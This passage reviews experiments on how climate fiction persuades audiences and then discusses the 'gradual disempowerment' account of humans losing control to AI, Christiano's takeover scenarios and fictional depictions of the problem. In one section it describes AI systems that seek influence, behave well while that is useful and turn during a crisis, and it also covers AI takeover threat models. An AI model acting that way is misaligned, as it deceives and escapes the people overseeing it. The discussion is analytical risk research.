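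*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on film, television, radio and podcasts, with 24,380 participants in total. Compared with people who saw or heard nothing, or something irrelevant, audiences moved towards a story's message by 0.28 standard deviations in their attitudes, 0.32 in their beliefs, 0.30 in their intentions and 0.21 in their behaviour. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to a position above 60 per cent of it.

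These averages probably overstate a film's effect in ordinary life. The average effect was 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. People watching in a laboratory have fewer distractions than people watching at home. Most of the experiments were about health or prejudice, so they are only indirect evidence about climate stories.

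Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message containing the same information. On average the stories did better by 0.23 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so stories may have a large advantage or none. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, pooled studies of environmental messages and were more positive. They found that stories made people see more risk and intend to do more, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on presentation, such as whether the figures were local.

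Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people want to watch them. This is plausible, since few people read IPCC reports for pleasure, but none of the experiments comparing stories with other messages let people choose what to watch. The advantage also depends on how a story reaches its audience. A novel with a melting glacier on the cover attracts people who already care about climate change, whereas *Madam Secretary* could reach people who had tuned in for the politics.

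### Being absorbed in a story

The usual explanation for how stories persuade is narrative transportation, or absorption, which combines attention, emotion and the sense of being in another place. In theory, people who are following a plot don't argue with the story's message. They may also come to see events as a character does, or copy characters who succeed.

Some evidence links the effect of climate stories to how absorbed people become in them. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* reports that in a 2020 experiment with two short stories, absorption and identification with the characters statistically explained part of the stories' effect. UIC Today's *Bringing people together on climate change* describes a study by Bieniek-Tobasco and colleagues in which Democrats began with a stronger sense of climate risk than Republicans. After both groups watched a video,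 the gap disappeared among the most absorbed viewers.

But the most absorbed Republicans may already have been open to the message, as in Merry and Payne's survey about *Don't Look Up*. The British trial is harder to reconcile with the theory. People who read about George were no more absorbed than people who read the IPCC text, and the animation increased donations without absorbing viewers more than the written version did. To test the theory properly, experimenters would have to vary absorption itself, perhaps by interrupting some viewers every few minutes.

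### How long do the effects last?

Rahmani and colleagues appear to contradict the 2020 experiment, in which the effects were undetectable after a month. They report that a story's average effect was 0.27 standard deviations when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited between a week and two years. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant.

The two results are compatible because Rahmani and colleagues mostly compared different experiments, with different stories and audiences, rather than the same people at different times. Suppose a short film has an effect of 0.25 on the day people watch it and none a month later, but the effect is measured only on that day. Suppose a long radio serial has an effect of 0.50 when it ends and 0.20 six months later, but the effect is measured only after six months. Pooling the two gives 0.25 immediately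 and 0.20 after a delay, which looks like almost no fading, although the film has lost its whole effect and the serial more than half.

The mixture of studies could also make the fading look worse than it is, because field experiments, which tend to find smaller effects, are more common among the delayed measurements. The average for delayed measurements is also imprecise, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.36. Rahmani and colleagues say that studies that follow the same people over time give clearer evidence, and that almost all of these show a decline.

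The climate experiments that returned to the same people fit that pattern.

| Study | Story | Last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues | A five-minute animation | 1–4 days | Climate donations 16% higher |
| *Climate Fiction, Real Impact* | One television episode | 7–10 days | Many effects, but generally weaker |
| Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues (2020) | One short story | One month | Nothing statistically significant |
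| Green, Eko and colleagues, in *Changing minds about climate change in Indonesia through a TV drama* | Two hours of drama and discussion | Five months | Knowledge, but hardly any change in attitudes |

An effect may have persisted without being statistically significant. The 2020 experiment had 1,671 participants, according to the British researchers' survey of earlier work. If they were divided equally into three groups, a difference between any two groups would have to be at least about 0.12 standard deviations to count as significant, and more if some participants dropped out, as they usually do. An effect of 0.20 that had halved in a month would therefore have been too small to count.

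The Indonesian study shows that different effects fade at different speeds. Green and colleagues asked 843 young adults in five cities to watch either four condensed episodes of *#CeritaKita*, a drama series about the environment, or an unrelated drama. Bodo, the hero of *#CeritaKita*, takes no interest in the climate until he sees floods, rubbish and deforestation in his community and falls in love with a woman who explains them. He later wins a local election. Within a week of watching, 54 per cent of the series' viewers knew that beef production contributes to water shortages, compared with 28 per cent of the control group. The series' viewers were also more willing to share posts about the environment and more supportive of Indonesia's pledge to stop deforestation.

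Five months later the researchers reached 626 of the same people. Viewers had forgotten some facts but still knew more than the control group, though they were no longer more willing to support the pledge or share posts. Green and colleagues suggest that other news pushes the subject aside and that viewers return to friends and families who think as they did before. Those friends and families may affect opinions more than knowledge, because they are unlikely to dispute a fact about beef and water, but an unpopular opinion is hard to maintain without support.

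### What researchers have not tested

The experiments use short stories, passages and single episodes because these fit into an hour or two. Schneider-Mayerson expects whole novels to have larger and longer effects, since people spend many hours with them. This is reasonable but almost untested. *Can a story change the climate*, an opinion piece by two climate novelists, cites a 2023 University of Southampton study in which 50 people read a novel called *Habitat Man*, and all but one changed their behaviour in at least one way. This result is hard to judge without knowing how many of 50 people who had read a detective novel would also report a greener habit if a researcher asked them.

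The usual proposal for keeping a story's effects from fading is repeated exposure. Schneider-Mayerson argues that the effects of single messages fade while those of repeated messages last, and Green and colleagues would like to see tests of drama that continues from season to season. No one has yet run such a test with climate stories, so the idea is a hope based on research into other subjects. Audiences also get little repetition now. The Norman Lear Center's *Glaring Absence* (2022) found climate-related words in only 2.8 per cent of the television and film scripts it examined, and short stories in *The New Yorker* seldom mention climate change either. *Madam Secretary* is an exception, with more such mentions than any American broadcast network other than its own.

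A book might also matter because of its effect on one reader with power. Schneider-Mayerson mentions the novels of Ayn Rand, whose influence on powerful people no survey of ordinary readers would detect. OpenGlobalRights' *Feel to act* describes how Nigel Topping, a senior official at the COP26 climate conference in 2021, invited Kim Stanley Robinson there after the success of *The Ministry for the Future*. The invitation shows that an official admired the novel, but not that it changed any delegate's position. A random sample of a thousand people is unlikely to include a central banker, so historians with access to letters and minutes may be better able than psychologists to study this kind of influence.

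It is also unclear whether stories about slow harm work better or worse than stories about disasters. In the 2020 experiment, Simpson's realist story and Bacigalupi's dystopia had similar effects, which is a little surprising if audiences need catastrophe to pay attention. But Simpson's story is about denial rather than gradual loss, and Bacigalupi's drought is itself a slow disaster. Most of the screen stories depend on something sudden, such as a typhoon or the death of a dog.

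*#CeritaKita* is probably the closest to a story of slow harm, because it deals with deforestation, rubbish and bad air as well as floods. Its viewers learned a good deal about causes but were hardly more likely than the control group to call deforestation an immediate problem. More than 92 per cent of the control group already did, however, which left little room for an increase. A fairer test would show two groups stories about the same family, town and losses, with the water arriving in one night in one version and over thirty years in the other.

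## How could people lose control to AI without anyone taking it?

Kulveit and colleagues describe how nearly everyone could lose power to AI without anyone setting out to take it. Their argument starts with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do.

### Why institutions look after people

People partly steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also respond to people because they can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, although it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

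A commuter can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and the commuter has wages to spend. Governments need productive workers to tax, so they build schools. They also need soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Even ideas have depended on people, since an ideology that ruined its believers' communities tended to disappear with them.

Suppose machines can do almost all of this more cheaply. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officers fears a rival that has replaced them. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which makes the machines harder to do without. Each decision is sensible for whoever makes it, and none requires an AI that wants power.

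As people are needed less, their deliberate ways of exercising control also weaken. Strikers can't stop a factory that runs without them, and consumers with no wages have little spending to withhold in a boycott. People may still vote, but for politicians who rely on AI for advice on what to propose, how to draft it and what existing law means.

When people lose influence in the economy, they lose it faster in politics and culture too. Most people expect one system to make up for losses in another, which *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (Kulveit, 2025) compares to a shell game, where the pea is always under a different cup. If wages disappear, for instance, the state can redistribute money, but that needs a government that listens to its citizens, and a government has less reason to listen once they neither fund it nor fight for it. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing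 profits on lobbying and advertising, which influence politics and culture.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably, perhaps better than ever, but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of taking back the decisions they handed over. For example, a pilot who turns on the autopilot is still in control as long as the off switch works.

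### A government that no longer needs its workers

An invented country shows how this could happen to a state. The figures are its government's yearly revenue in billions of dollars.

| Source of revenue | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 80 | 20 |
| Taxes on AI companies | 5 | 250 |
| Everything else | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

A general strike that halves the first row costs the government 40 per cent of its revenue at the start and about 3 per cent twenty years later. If the AI companies move abroad, the government loses 5 per cent at the start and 83 per cent at the end. Ministers don't have to dislike voters to notice that the companies leaving has become the more serious threat.

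The government can easily afford to pay every citizen an income, and people may be delighted with it for years. But they now depend on the state for money, and it no longer needs revenue from them. Universities no longer raise revenue by producing skilled workers, so they are an obvious place to cut spending. When the AI companies ask for looser rules, the finance minister supports the request because the companies fund everyone's income.

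David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, described a further step to Rob Wiblin in a podcast recorded in August 2025. If 30 or 40 per cent of people have no job to go to, they can protest all day, and a government that fears collapse may restrict protest. Governments used to have a reason to avoid such restrictions, because workers have to move around freely to do their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil money and so depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples because their citizens can live fairly well on oil money and still have little say in how they are governed.

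But oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway has earned a lot from oil for decades and is still a democracy, though most Norwegians also work and pay taxes. The invented country also has plenty of money to tax, and its voters far outnumber the owners of its AI companies. Those voters lose control only if elections stop deciding policy, perhaps because every party fears that the companies will leave or that a rival country will get ahead.

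### Christiano's whimper

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback, published an earlier version of the idea in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that the usual picture of a malicious AI suddenly overpowering humanity was probably wrong. His first point was that machine learning works by trial and error, so it makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure and helps less with the others. It is easier, for example, to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true.

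At first the measures are good enough. Later, companies profit by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers only convince them that their money is having an effect. People notice some of this and correct it, until the corrections also become too complicated and they hand those to machines. Christiano, who called this "going out with a whimper", thought there might never be a point when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

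The second half of the essay describes a sudden failure, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence, behave well while that is useful, and stop behaving well during a crisis such as a war or a cyberattack.

Christiano presented both halves as what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI did as it was told.

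By November 2026 Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, was warning of a much faster loss of control. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that even an American president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year at nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50 per cent if the companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

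He had already acknowledged in the 2019 essay that if AI improved fast enough, events would look more like the picture he was criticising, so he hasn't simply changed his mind.

### Couldn't the owners tell it to stop?

If AI does as it is told, somebody must be giving the orders. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a detailed critique, points out that people will still own the companies, land and machines even when nobody earns a wage. All income will go to these owners unless AI systems earn money too, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The critique therefore expects a small number of people to end up with nearly all the power. It guesses that a future in which everybody loses power even though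 AI does what people want is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

Duvenaud answers that ownership has failed to protect people before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet other people got most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats mostly didn't own the factories, whereas today's investors do own the AI companies. His other example, kings who kept the throne but lost the power to decide anything, is a closer match. He admits he can't conclusively rule out people collecting a small income forever.

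Kulveit replies differently, by asking whose orders the AI obeys. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, and by the time those systems are very powerful, weaker AI will already have changed how these organisations work. An ordinary person is unlikely to own such a system that acts only for them.

The critique makes the stronger case that power is likely to end up with the owners, but that outcome is still bad for anyone who owns no shares. Even in the critique's account, the process would differ from a coup. The owners could let competition run its course, and everyone else would lose their influence without anyone plotting it.

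### Hasn't automation always made people richer?

Earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do the more complicated work as well. In their simple model, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. Workers in that model could not tell from a decade of rising wages whether their wages would last. Duvenaud also expects the early years to go well, with cheap goods and better services. He thinks the danger comes when people have to compete with a vast machine economy for land or power.

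In *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026), a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts the starting assumption that institutions were serving people well before AI. The critic cites a study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If that is right, citizens have less influence to lose than Kulveit and colleagues assume, and are in a worse position to defend it. But a government that ignores what most voters want may still need them healthy enough to work.

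### People who profit and people who resist

Identifiable people will make a great deal of money from replacing workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI companies have a reason to fight regulation. But they argue that people could lose control without anyone planning it, because a company director who refused to replace staff would lose business to one who replaced theirs. Journalists can fairly blame an AI company for obstructing a law, as they can an oil company, even if closing that company would change little.

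Jedlička expects the people who lose out to organise. He points out that the gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters made limits on AI one of their demands in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers could soften the shock there.

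He is right that the paper says too little about conflict, though his examples are less encouraging than he suggests. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Screenwriters could strike because studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of power to disappear. They also expect AI to help governments predict and shut down unrest, and they expect any country that holds back on AI to fall behind. So resistance has the best chance while employers and armies still need people.

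### A sudden takeover may come first

Kulveit accepts that his argument matters most if no rapid loss of control happens first. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that people lose some control gradually before AI systems take over more abruptly. On Christiano's latest estimates, there may be little time for a gradual loss of control.

The two dangers can still add to each other. A government that has already handed its army and civil service to AI would be easier for a hostile AI system or a few ambitious people to seize. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that researchers can leave the slow problem until later, because they will understand it better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them. Waiting is sensible only if the institutions that would have to respond still answer to people by then.

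### Is anyone measuring it?

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues reported that wages and other pay made up about 60 per cent of the American economy, as they had for over a century, so by that measure people had not yet begun to lose control to AI. They also acknowledged that versions of Claude and ChatGPT had helped write and edit their paper.

A more recent example comes from the trading firm Jane Street, in a recruitment advertisement on Patel's podcast in November 2026. The firm has begun to use formal methods, which check mathematically that a program does what it should. Ron Minsky, who co-heads its technology group, said that AI coding agents had made these checks both easier to apply and more important. Programmers there evidently have agents write some of the code and then do some of the checking. This fits the pattern Christiano described in 2019, although one firm's advertisement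 is thin evidence about a whole economy.

Researchers have tried to build better measures. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) tracks investment in AI, companies' adoption of it, robots and energy demand. These figures measure how much machinery there is, but not who makes the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for harm in people's actual use of language models, such as users coming away with a distorted picture of reality. It warns that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

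*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture with four parts: how much popular work people create, how much of the selection they do, how much they deal with each other rather than with AI, and how varied AI's output is. Each part has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a country scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, its index is 0.65. If selection has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the index is 0.44. Each country would set the weights to suit its own priorities, so a government could raise its index by changing the weights, without giving anyone more influence.

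*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that this kind of loss of control still needs a formal definition, even for armies, and that people might not detect it until they had already given up their authority.

### How well it fits the definition

An agentless catastrophe has many small causes and happens gradually, without anyone intending it. Gradual disempowerment would have many small causes, because millions of managers, officials and customers would each choose a machine over a person. But they would buy from a fairly small number of AI companies, so a government could find the suppliers more easily than it could find everyone who burns fuel.

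The process is slower than a coup but could be faster than sea-level rise, which takes centuries. It could take decades or, at the present speed of AI research, much less. It could also end abruptly, as in the second half of Christiano's essay.

Lack of intent is the most doubtful of the three. The people who replace workers want lower costs, and few of them want humanity to lose its influence. But if power ends up with a small group of owners, they will probably notice long before the process is complete that it benefits them. From then on, they would be choosing to let it continue.

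## Is gradual AI disempowerment harder to narrate than climate change?

A novelist who writes about climate change can describe a flooded street. If people gradually lose their influence to AI, the street may show no damage and may even be cleaner than before. Much of the loss would happen in offices and homes, which novelists know how to describe, but readers may be so used to such scenes that they don't notice the loss.

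### No measure and few bodies

Robinson could use carbon dioxide figures to show whether things were improving, but there is no equivalent measure of human influence. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, lists "How would we find out if we have been gradually disempowered?" among the questions that still need work.

In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), a long imaginary history, the blogger L Rudolf L measures robot labor by the number of people needed to do the same work. The robots do the work of about a billion people in 2035 and 4.5 trillion in 2040. The author admits that this number makes less sense over time, because the robots soon do things that no person ever did. It also can't show who gives the robots their orders.

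Climate writers can show dead people and ruined places. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) imagines a future in which AI never becomes cleverer than a very bright person and nobody seizes power. People have everything they need and endless entertainment, and they stop attempting much else. The scenario includes the line "Instead, we go gently." One reader took "go" to mean that humanity dies out, and others joined an argument about birth rates. A co-author then had to explain that the line was about the end of human endeavour, though the authors also expected the population to collapse. Even people who had just read the scenario found it easier to discuss deaths than the loss it was mainly about.

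Kulveit and colleagues think that human culture might even seem to flourish while losing influence. They compare this with the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider audience than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. A novelist could spend a chapter on a crowded, joyful festival and never show the loss of influence. The comparison is less useful for plotting because settlers and soldiers took the land, which gives that history identifiable culprits and dates.

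### Grateful people and reasonable steps

Victims in climate novels usually know that something has hurt them, whereas people who hand decisions to AI may be pleased with the result. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in a thousand, though the share rose over time and was higher when people discussed relationships. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages on matters that depended on their own values, and apparently sent them word for word. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

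Suppose a man sends his estranged sister an apology that Claude wrote. She is moved, he is relieved, and they meet for lunch. He would be offended if anyone called him a victim, and it isn't obvious that he is one. To depict this as disempowerment, a novelist would have to make the reader uneasy about a lunch that they both enjoy.

Climate change also consists of steps that seem reasonable to the people who take them. But unlike refusing to fly, a character's refusal to use AI might harm other people. Suppose software diagnoses cancer more accurately than a hospital's doctors, and one doctor insists on overruling it on principle. Some of her patients will die as a result, and most readers will side against her.

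Gradual disempowerment is also harder to narrate because people would be losing the power to change what happens, which a protagonist normally needs. Under climate change, a farmer whose land has flooded can still decide whether to leave or rebuild. The difficulty is limited, though, because a protagonist has to try but doesn't have to succeed. In Franz Kafka's *The Castle*, K. spends the whole book trying to reach officials who won't see him. Kafka's method would suit a story about someone shut out by an AI bureaucracy. It would work less well for a society in which most people have stopped trying because they are content.

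### A catastrophe that talks

Unlike rising seas, an AI can speak, which tempts writers to make it the villain. In joec's *I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (2026), a teenager called Seth wakes early to find a message on his phone from an AI. It politely tells him that he and his family are safe, that it controls every device connected to the internet, and that it can make anyone unconscious. Within a page, the reader has an opponent with a plan, which suits a story about an overnight takeover.

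Writers face the same temptation with stories that could have been about a gradual loss. In Brendan Nugent's novel *The Sentient Ones*, set in Britain in 2070, AI has saved people from the worst of climate change. Nugent could have written about a grateful country that gives up one decision after another, but according to Cliftop Publishing's *AI and the price of salvation* (2026), the AI decides that stability matters more than liberty and compliance more than consent, which makes it a dictator with opinions and a policy.

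Ecker (2025), in *Inhuman Intelligence*, makes a related complaint about Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC* (2023), a novel about the origins of computing and AI. Ecker thinks Labatut fears rule by an alien intelligence without realising that one governs us already. Ecker reviews the novel alongside a book on Marx, so this intelligence is presumably capitalism. If so, the complaint helps to explain why a novelist who wants to give an impersonal force a voice is tempted to choose a chatbot, since nobody can hold a conversation with an economy.

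### One career, familiar rooms and company names

Writers about AI have an easier timescale. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years. A character could start work in an office where people make the decisions and still be there when AI makes them. A novelist who wants to show the sea rising needs several generations, or a family that moves to lower ground as quickly as Turner's.

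A character who has lived through the whole change can also remember how things were before. That may help less than expected if people get used to AI as quickly as they get used to unusual weather. If the change takes only two or three years, readers may find it hard to distinguish from a takeover.

Offices and homes are also easier to describe than the atmosphere. *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* describes office workers around 2030 who come in, hold a team meeting, check on the AIs and approve a few decisions because a law or contract requires a human to do it. This takes a few hours, and they spend the rest of the day chatting or looking at their phones. Many feel quietly guilty, and the human resources department is more powerful than ever. A comic novelist could write a whole book about this office without including any robots.

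Stories about AI can name companies as well. L Rudolf L uses real ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lenthall-Cleary and his co-authors prefer joke names such as ShutAI and Beevil, which give their scenario a satirical tone. Real names connect a vast process to employers and products that readers know. But L Rudolf L told a reader that the history stops mentioning companies in the mid-to-late 2030s. By then AI systems make nearly all the decisions, and the people who own things on paper no longer understand what is happening. A novelist who made a company the antagonist would lose it at about the point where the loss of control became serious.

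### How realism could include the loss and hide it

Gradual disempowerment would consist almost entirely of the probable, everyday events that, according to Ghosh, suit the realist novel. For example, a firm doesn't replace a manager who retires, a son asks a chatbot for advice instead of asking his father, and a minister signs a document after reading only a summary. Readers would find these events believable, so if Ghosh is right about the realist novel, a novelist could depict the whole process without breaking the form's rules.

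The same rules of realist fiction could keep readers from noticing gradual disempowerment. In his essay for The American Scholar, Ghosh writes that the gestures with which a realist novel conjures up reality "are actually a concealment of the real". Usually the everyday details, or "fillers", hide a dramatic event. In a novel about gradual disempowerment, those details would be the catastrophe, but readers have had two centuries of practice treating them as background.

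Suppose a novelist writes 300 pages about a divorce, and the husband or wife leaves forty decisions to software, such as which school to choose, what to tell the lawyer or how to vote. Reviewers would probably praise the picture of modern life and then discuss the divorce. The book would contain everything that matters about people's loss of influence to software, but hardly anyone would notice it.

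The novelist couldn't solve this by leaving out the divorce, because a novel still needs some exceptional moments. Gradual disempowerment has few, so the novelist has to find them elsewhere, and the reader's attention goes there.

This is partly true of climate change too. Characters in novels have driven cars for a century, and few readers have thought about the exhaust. But climate change eventually causes floods, and a flood in chapter twenty can make a reader think again about the cars in chapter one. Ghosh writes that his ancestors lived beside the Padma river in what is now Bangladesh and took it for granted until the 1850s, when it suddenly changed course and drowned their village. He imagines that they recognised that day how much the river had shaped their lives. People whose government and employers have slowly stopped needing them may never experience a sudden event that makes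 them recognise what has changed.

Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989) suggests that a skilled realist can get around the problem. The narrator, the butler Stevens, talks at length about polishing silver and organising staff. These are fillers, but through them the reader learns that he has handed over his moral judgement to his employer, Lord Darlington, who wants Britain to appease Nazi Germany. Stevens hardly admits what he has lost until the end, but the reader sees it much earlier.

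Ishiguro could rely on readers knowing what the Nazis went on to do. A novelist writing today about people handing their judgement to AI can't rely on similar knowledge, because nobody knows how it will turn out, and many readers will think the characters are being sensible. Realism would therefore hide the loss mainly from a novel's first readers. Taylor found climate change throughout older fiction once he knew what to look for, and a reader in 2060 might similarly find many warnings in the ordinary office novels of the 2020s.

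### What writers have tried

Most writers on gradual disempowerment have avoided the realist novel. In L Rudolf L's science fiction short story *A Disneyland Without Children* (2023), two explorers reach a planet covered in grey factories that still make phones, cars and purple plush toys, though no one is left to use them. In a cave they find a skeleton and a cabinet of data, including a film about the planet's history. The film ends with about thirty news headlines and a message from a survivor who is rich on paper but cannot find food.

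| Work | Protagonist | Where the loss becomes visible | Villain or sudden disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Disneyland Without Children* | Two visitors from another planet | Headlines, useless products and a skeleton | No villain on the planet; a separate threat, the Blight, is spreading through space |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* | None; mostly companies and countries | Office routines, then statistics | Murderous dictators in poorer countries |
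| BlueDot's scene | "You", in 2040 | "You" try to do something that matters and can't | None |
| *A Medium Scenario* | None after the opening | The contrast with the last Moon landing | None |
| *The Sentient Ones* | Not stated by the publisher | A new social order | The AI rulers |

L Rudolf L explained in a comment on *A Disneyland Without Children* why this kind of story is hard to tell. A faithful summary would say that many people were "compelled by local incentives towards collective loss of control", and L Rudolf L pretends to fall asleep while writing it. L Rudolf L therefore started from an image instead of a plot. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" to describe a society full of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, and L Rudolf L wanted to show such a wonderland disfiguring itself as it grew.

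The image is memorable, but it shows what is left after the decline, which is told through the headlines. In an early one, three-quarters of chief executives admit to using AI to help write emails. Later, police cannot carry out a raid on a company because their largely automated force won't comply, and trains run over a crowd of protesters without slowing down. Headlines cover years quickly, but editors print what is unusual, so they leave out the thousands of small decisions that are hardest to dramatise.

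The story is also more dramatic than one in which people lose influence but stay comfortable. The planet's people starve, which lets L Rudolf L include a skeleton. The Blight, which is destroying life in one star system after another, gives Alice and Charlie an urgent reason to explore. The products are there partly because they made a better story, and the plush toys make the least economic sense. When a reader asked who was buying all these products, L Rudolf L replied that AI-run companies could trade with one another, but conceded that it wasn't obvious who would buy the toys.

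*A History of the Future, 2025-2040* comes closer to ordinary life. In it, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, gets a government loan for ten plumbing robots. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the accounts, so he has almost nothing to do, but he can call himself a small-business owner instead of a man on welfare. His situation gets only a few sentences, though it would make a good short story. Elsewhere, North Korea's rulers let much of the population starve and some dictators murder civilians for amusement. L Rudolf L explains that rulers with robot soldiers no longer fear a revolt. But these horrors have culprits and are much easier to remember than Joe Smith.

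In the last paragraphs of L Rudolf L's scenario, the AIs do what people tell them, yet most people watch helplessly as machines spread across the solar system. One reader who liked the scenario asked why people needed to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful to them. L Rudolf L answered that the result depends much more on which patterns of activity spread fastest than on what each person asks for. The idea is clear enough, but no character in the scenario experiences it. *Introducing AI 2027* names L Rudolf L as a forerunner of its scenario, in which change happens much faster.

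BlueDot makes the reader the main character. "You" arrive in 2040 to find plenty of money, personalised entertainment and charming AI companions, then realise that there is no work to do, that other people are busy with their chatbots, and that elections can't change a system too complicated for any government. The scene is only two paragraphs long, so BlueDot states the realisation in a sentence and calls the place a "human zoo", whereas a novelist would have to lead a character to that conclusion. The character also arrives from outside and has no years of small decisions to look back on.

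*A Medium Scenario* opens in December 1972, as two astronauts leave the Moon without knowing that they will be the last to walk on it. It then jumps to 2025 and describes new AI products and a social network filled with AI videos. The opening sets a high standard for judging a future of passive entertainment, but it also weakens the case against AI, because people had stopped going to the Moon half a century before chatbots.

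Other writers use an existing disaster story or a machine character. *Noah, AI and Gradual Disempowerment* warns about a decline in human thinking and agency, then tells the story of Noah's flood. It describes the flood as gradual, but most readers will remember it as forty days of rain sent by an angry God. MediaPost's *A Beach Read With An AI Protagonist* (2026) recommends *The Delivery*, a novella about a family that gets a robot. The novella's protagonist is the AI, although a household would be a good place to show people giving up small decisions.

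Readers of both BlueDot's scene and *A Medium Scenario* thought of Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), in which robots look after the cheerful, overweight passengers of a spaceship. The loss is visible in the passengers' bodies, and they have almost forgotten how to walk. Nobody oppresses them for most of the film, but Pixar still added a villain for the last part, an autopilot that tries to stop the captain from taking everyone home. The captain saves them by switching it off.

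### A town council that stops overruling its software

A realist writing about gradual disempowerment would have to work with scenes like this one. The planning committee of Harnby, an invented English town, meets on a Thursday evening. Software now recommends a decision on each of its roughly 200 cases a year. Councillors changed 30 of the recommendations in the first year and two last year.

Tonight the software recommends closing the footbridge to the allotments and spending the money on a crossing outside the school. Ruth Pell, who chairs the committee, dislikes the idea but can't say what is wrong with it. The last time the councillors overruled the software, over a bus route, pensioners stood in the rain all winter and it cost £200,000 to change the route back. The engineer who could have priced repairs to the bridge has retired, and the council didn't replace him. Pell asks the software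 for the best case against its own recommendation. It gives her a fair one that isn't very convincing, and the committee votes to close the bridge.

Under "any other business", the clerk suggests dropping "Members' amendments" from future agendas, because nobody has used it for months. No one objects. The meeting ends at twenty past seven, and Pell is pleased to be home in time for dinner.

The committee has followed a sequence that Subramanyam Sahoo described in a 2026 paper, summarised in *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*. People are less efficient than AI, so they delegate more to it. They then lose the ability to do the work themselves, which makes it harder for them to resist. The scene includes all of this, but most readers would probably think it was about a bridge, not disempowerment.

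A historian looking back, like Oreskes and Conway's scholar of 2393, could call this the night when Harnby stopped governing itself. Readers would then pay attention to the clerk's suggestion, though nobody in the room does. But the historian would need a reason to choose this meeting. Oreskes and Conway could date their collapse by the break-up of an ice sheet, whereas any of fifty meetings in Harnby would do as well, and the council could put the item back next month. The method also needs a future in which a historian is free to investigate what happened and has readers who care. If the historian is human, the reader may conclude that people got their influence back.

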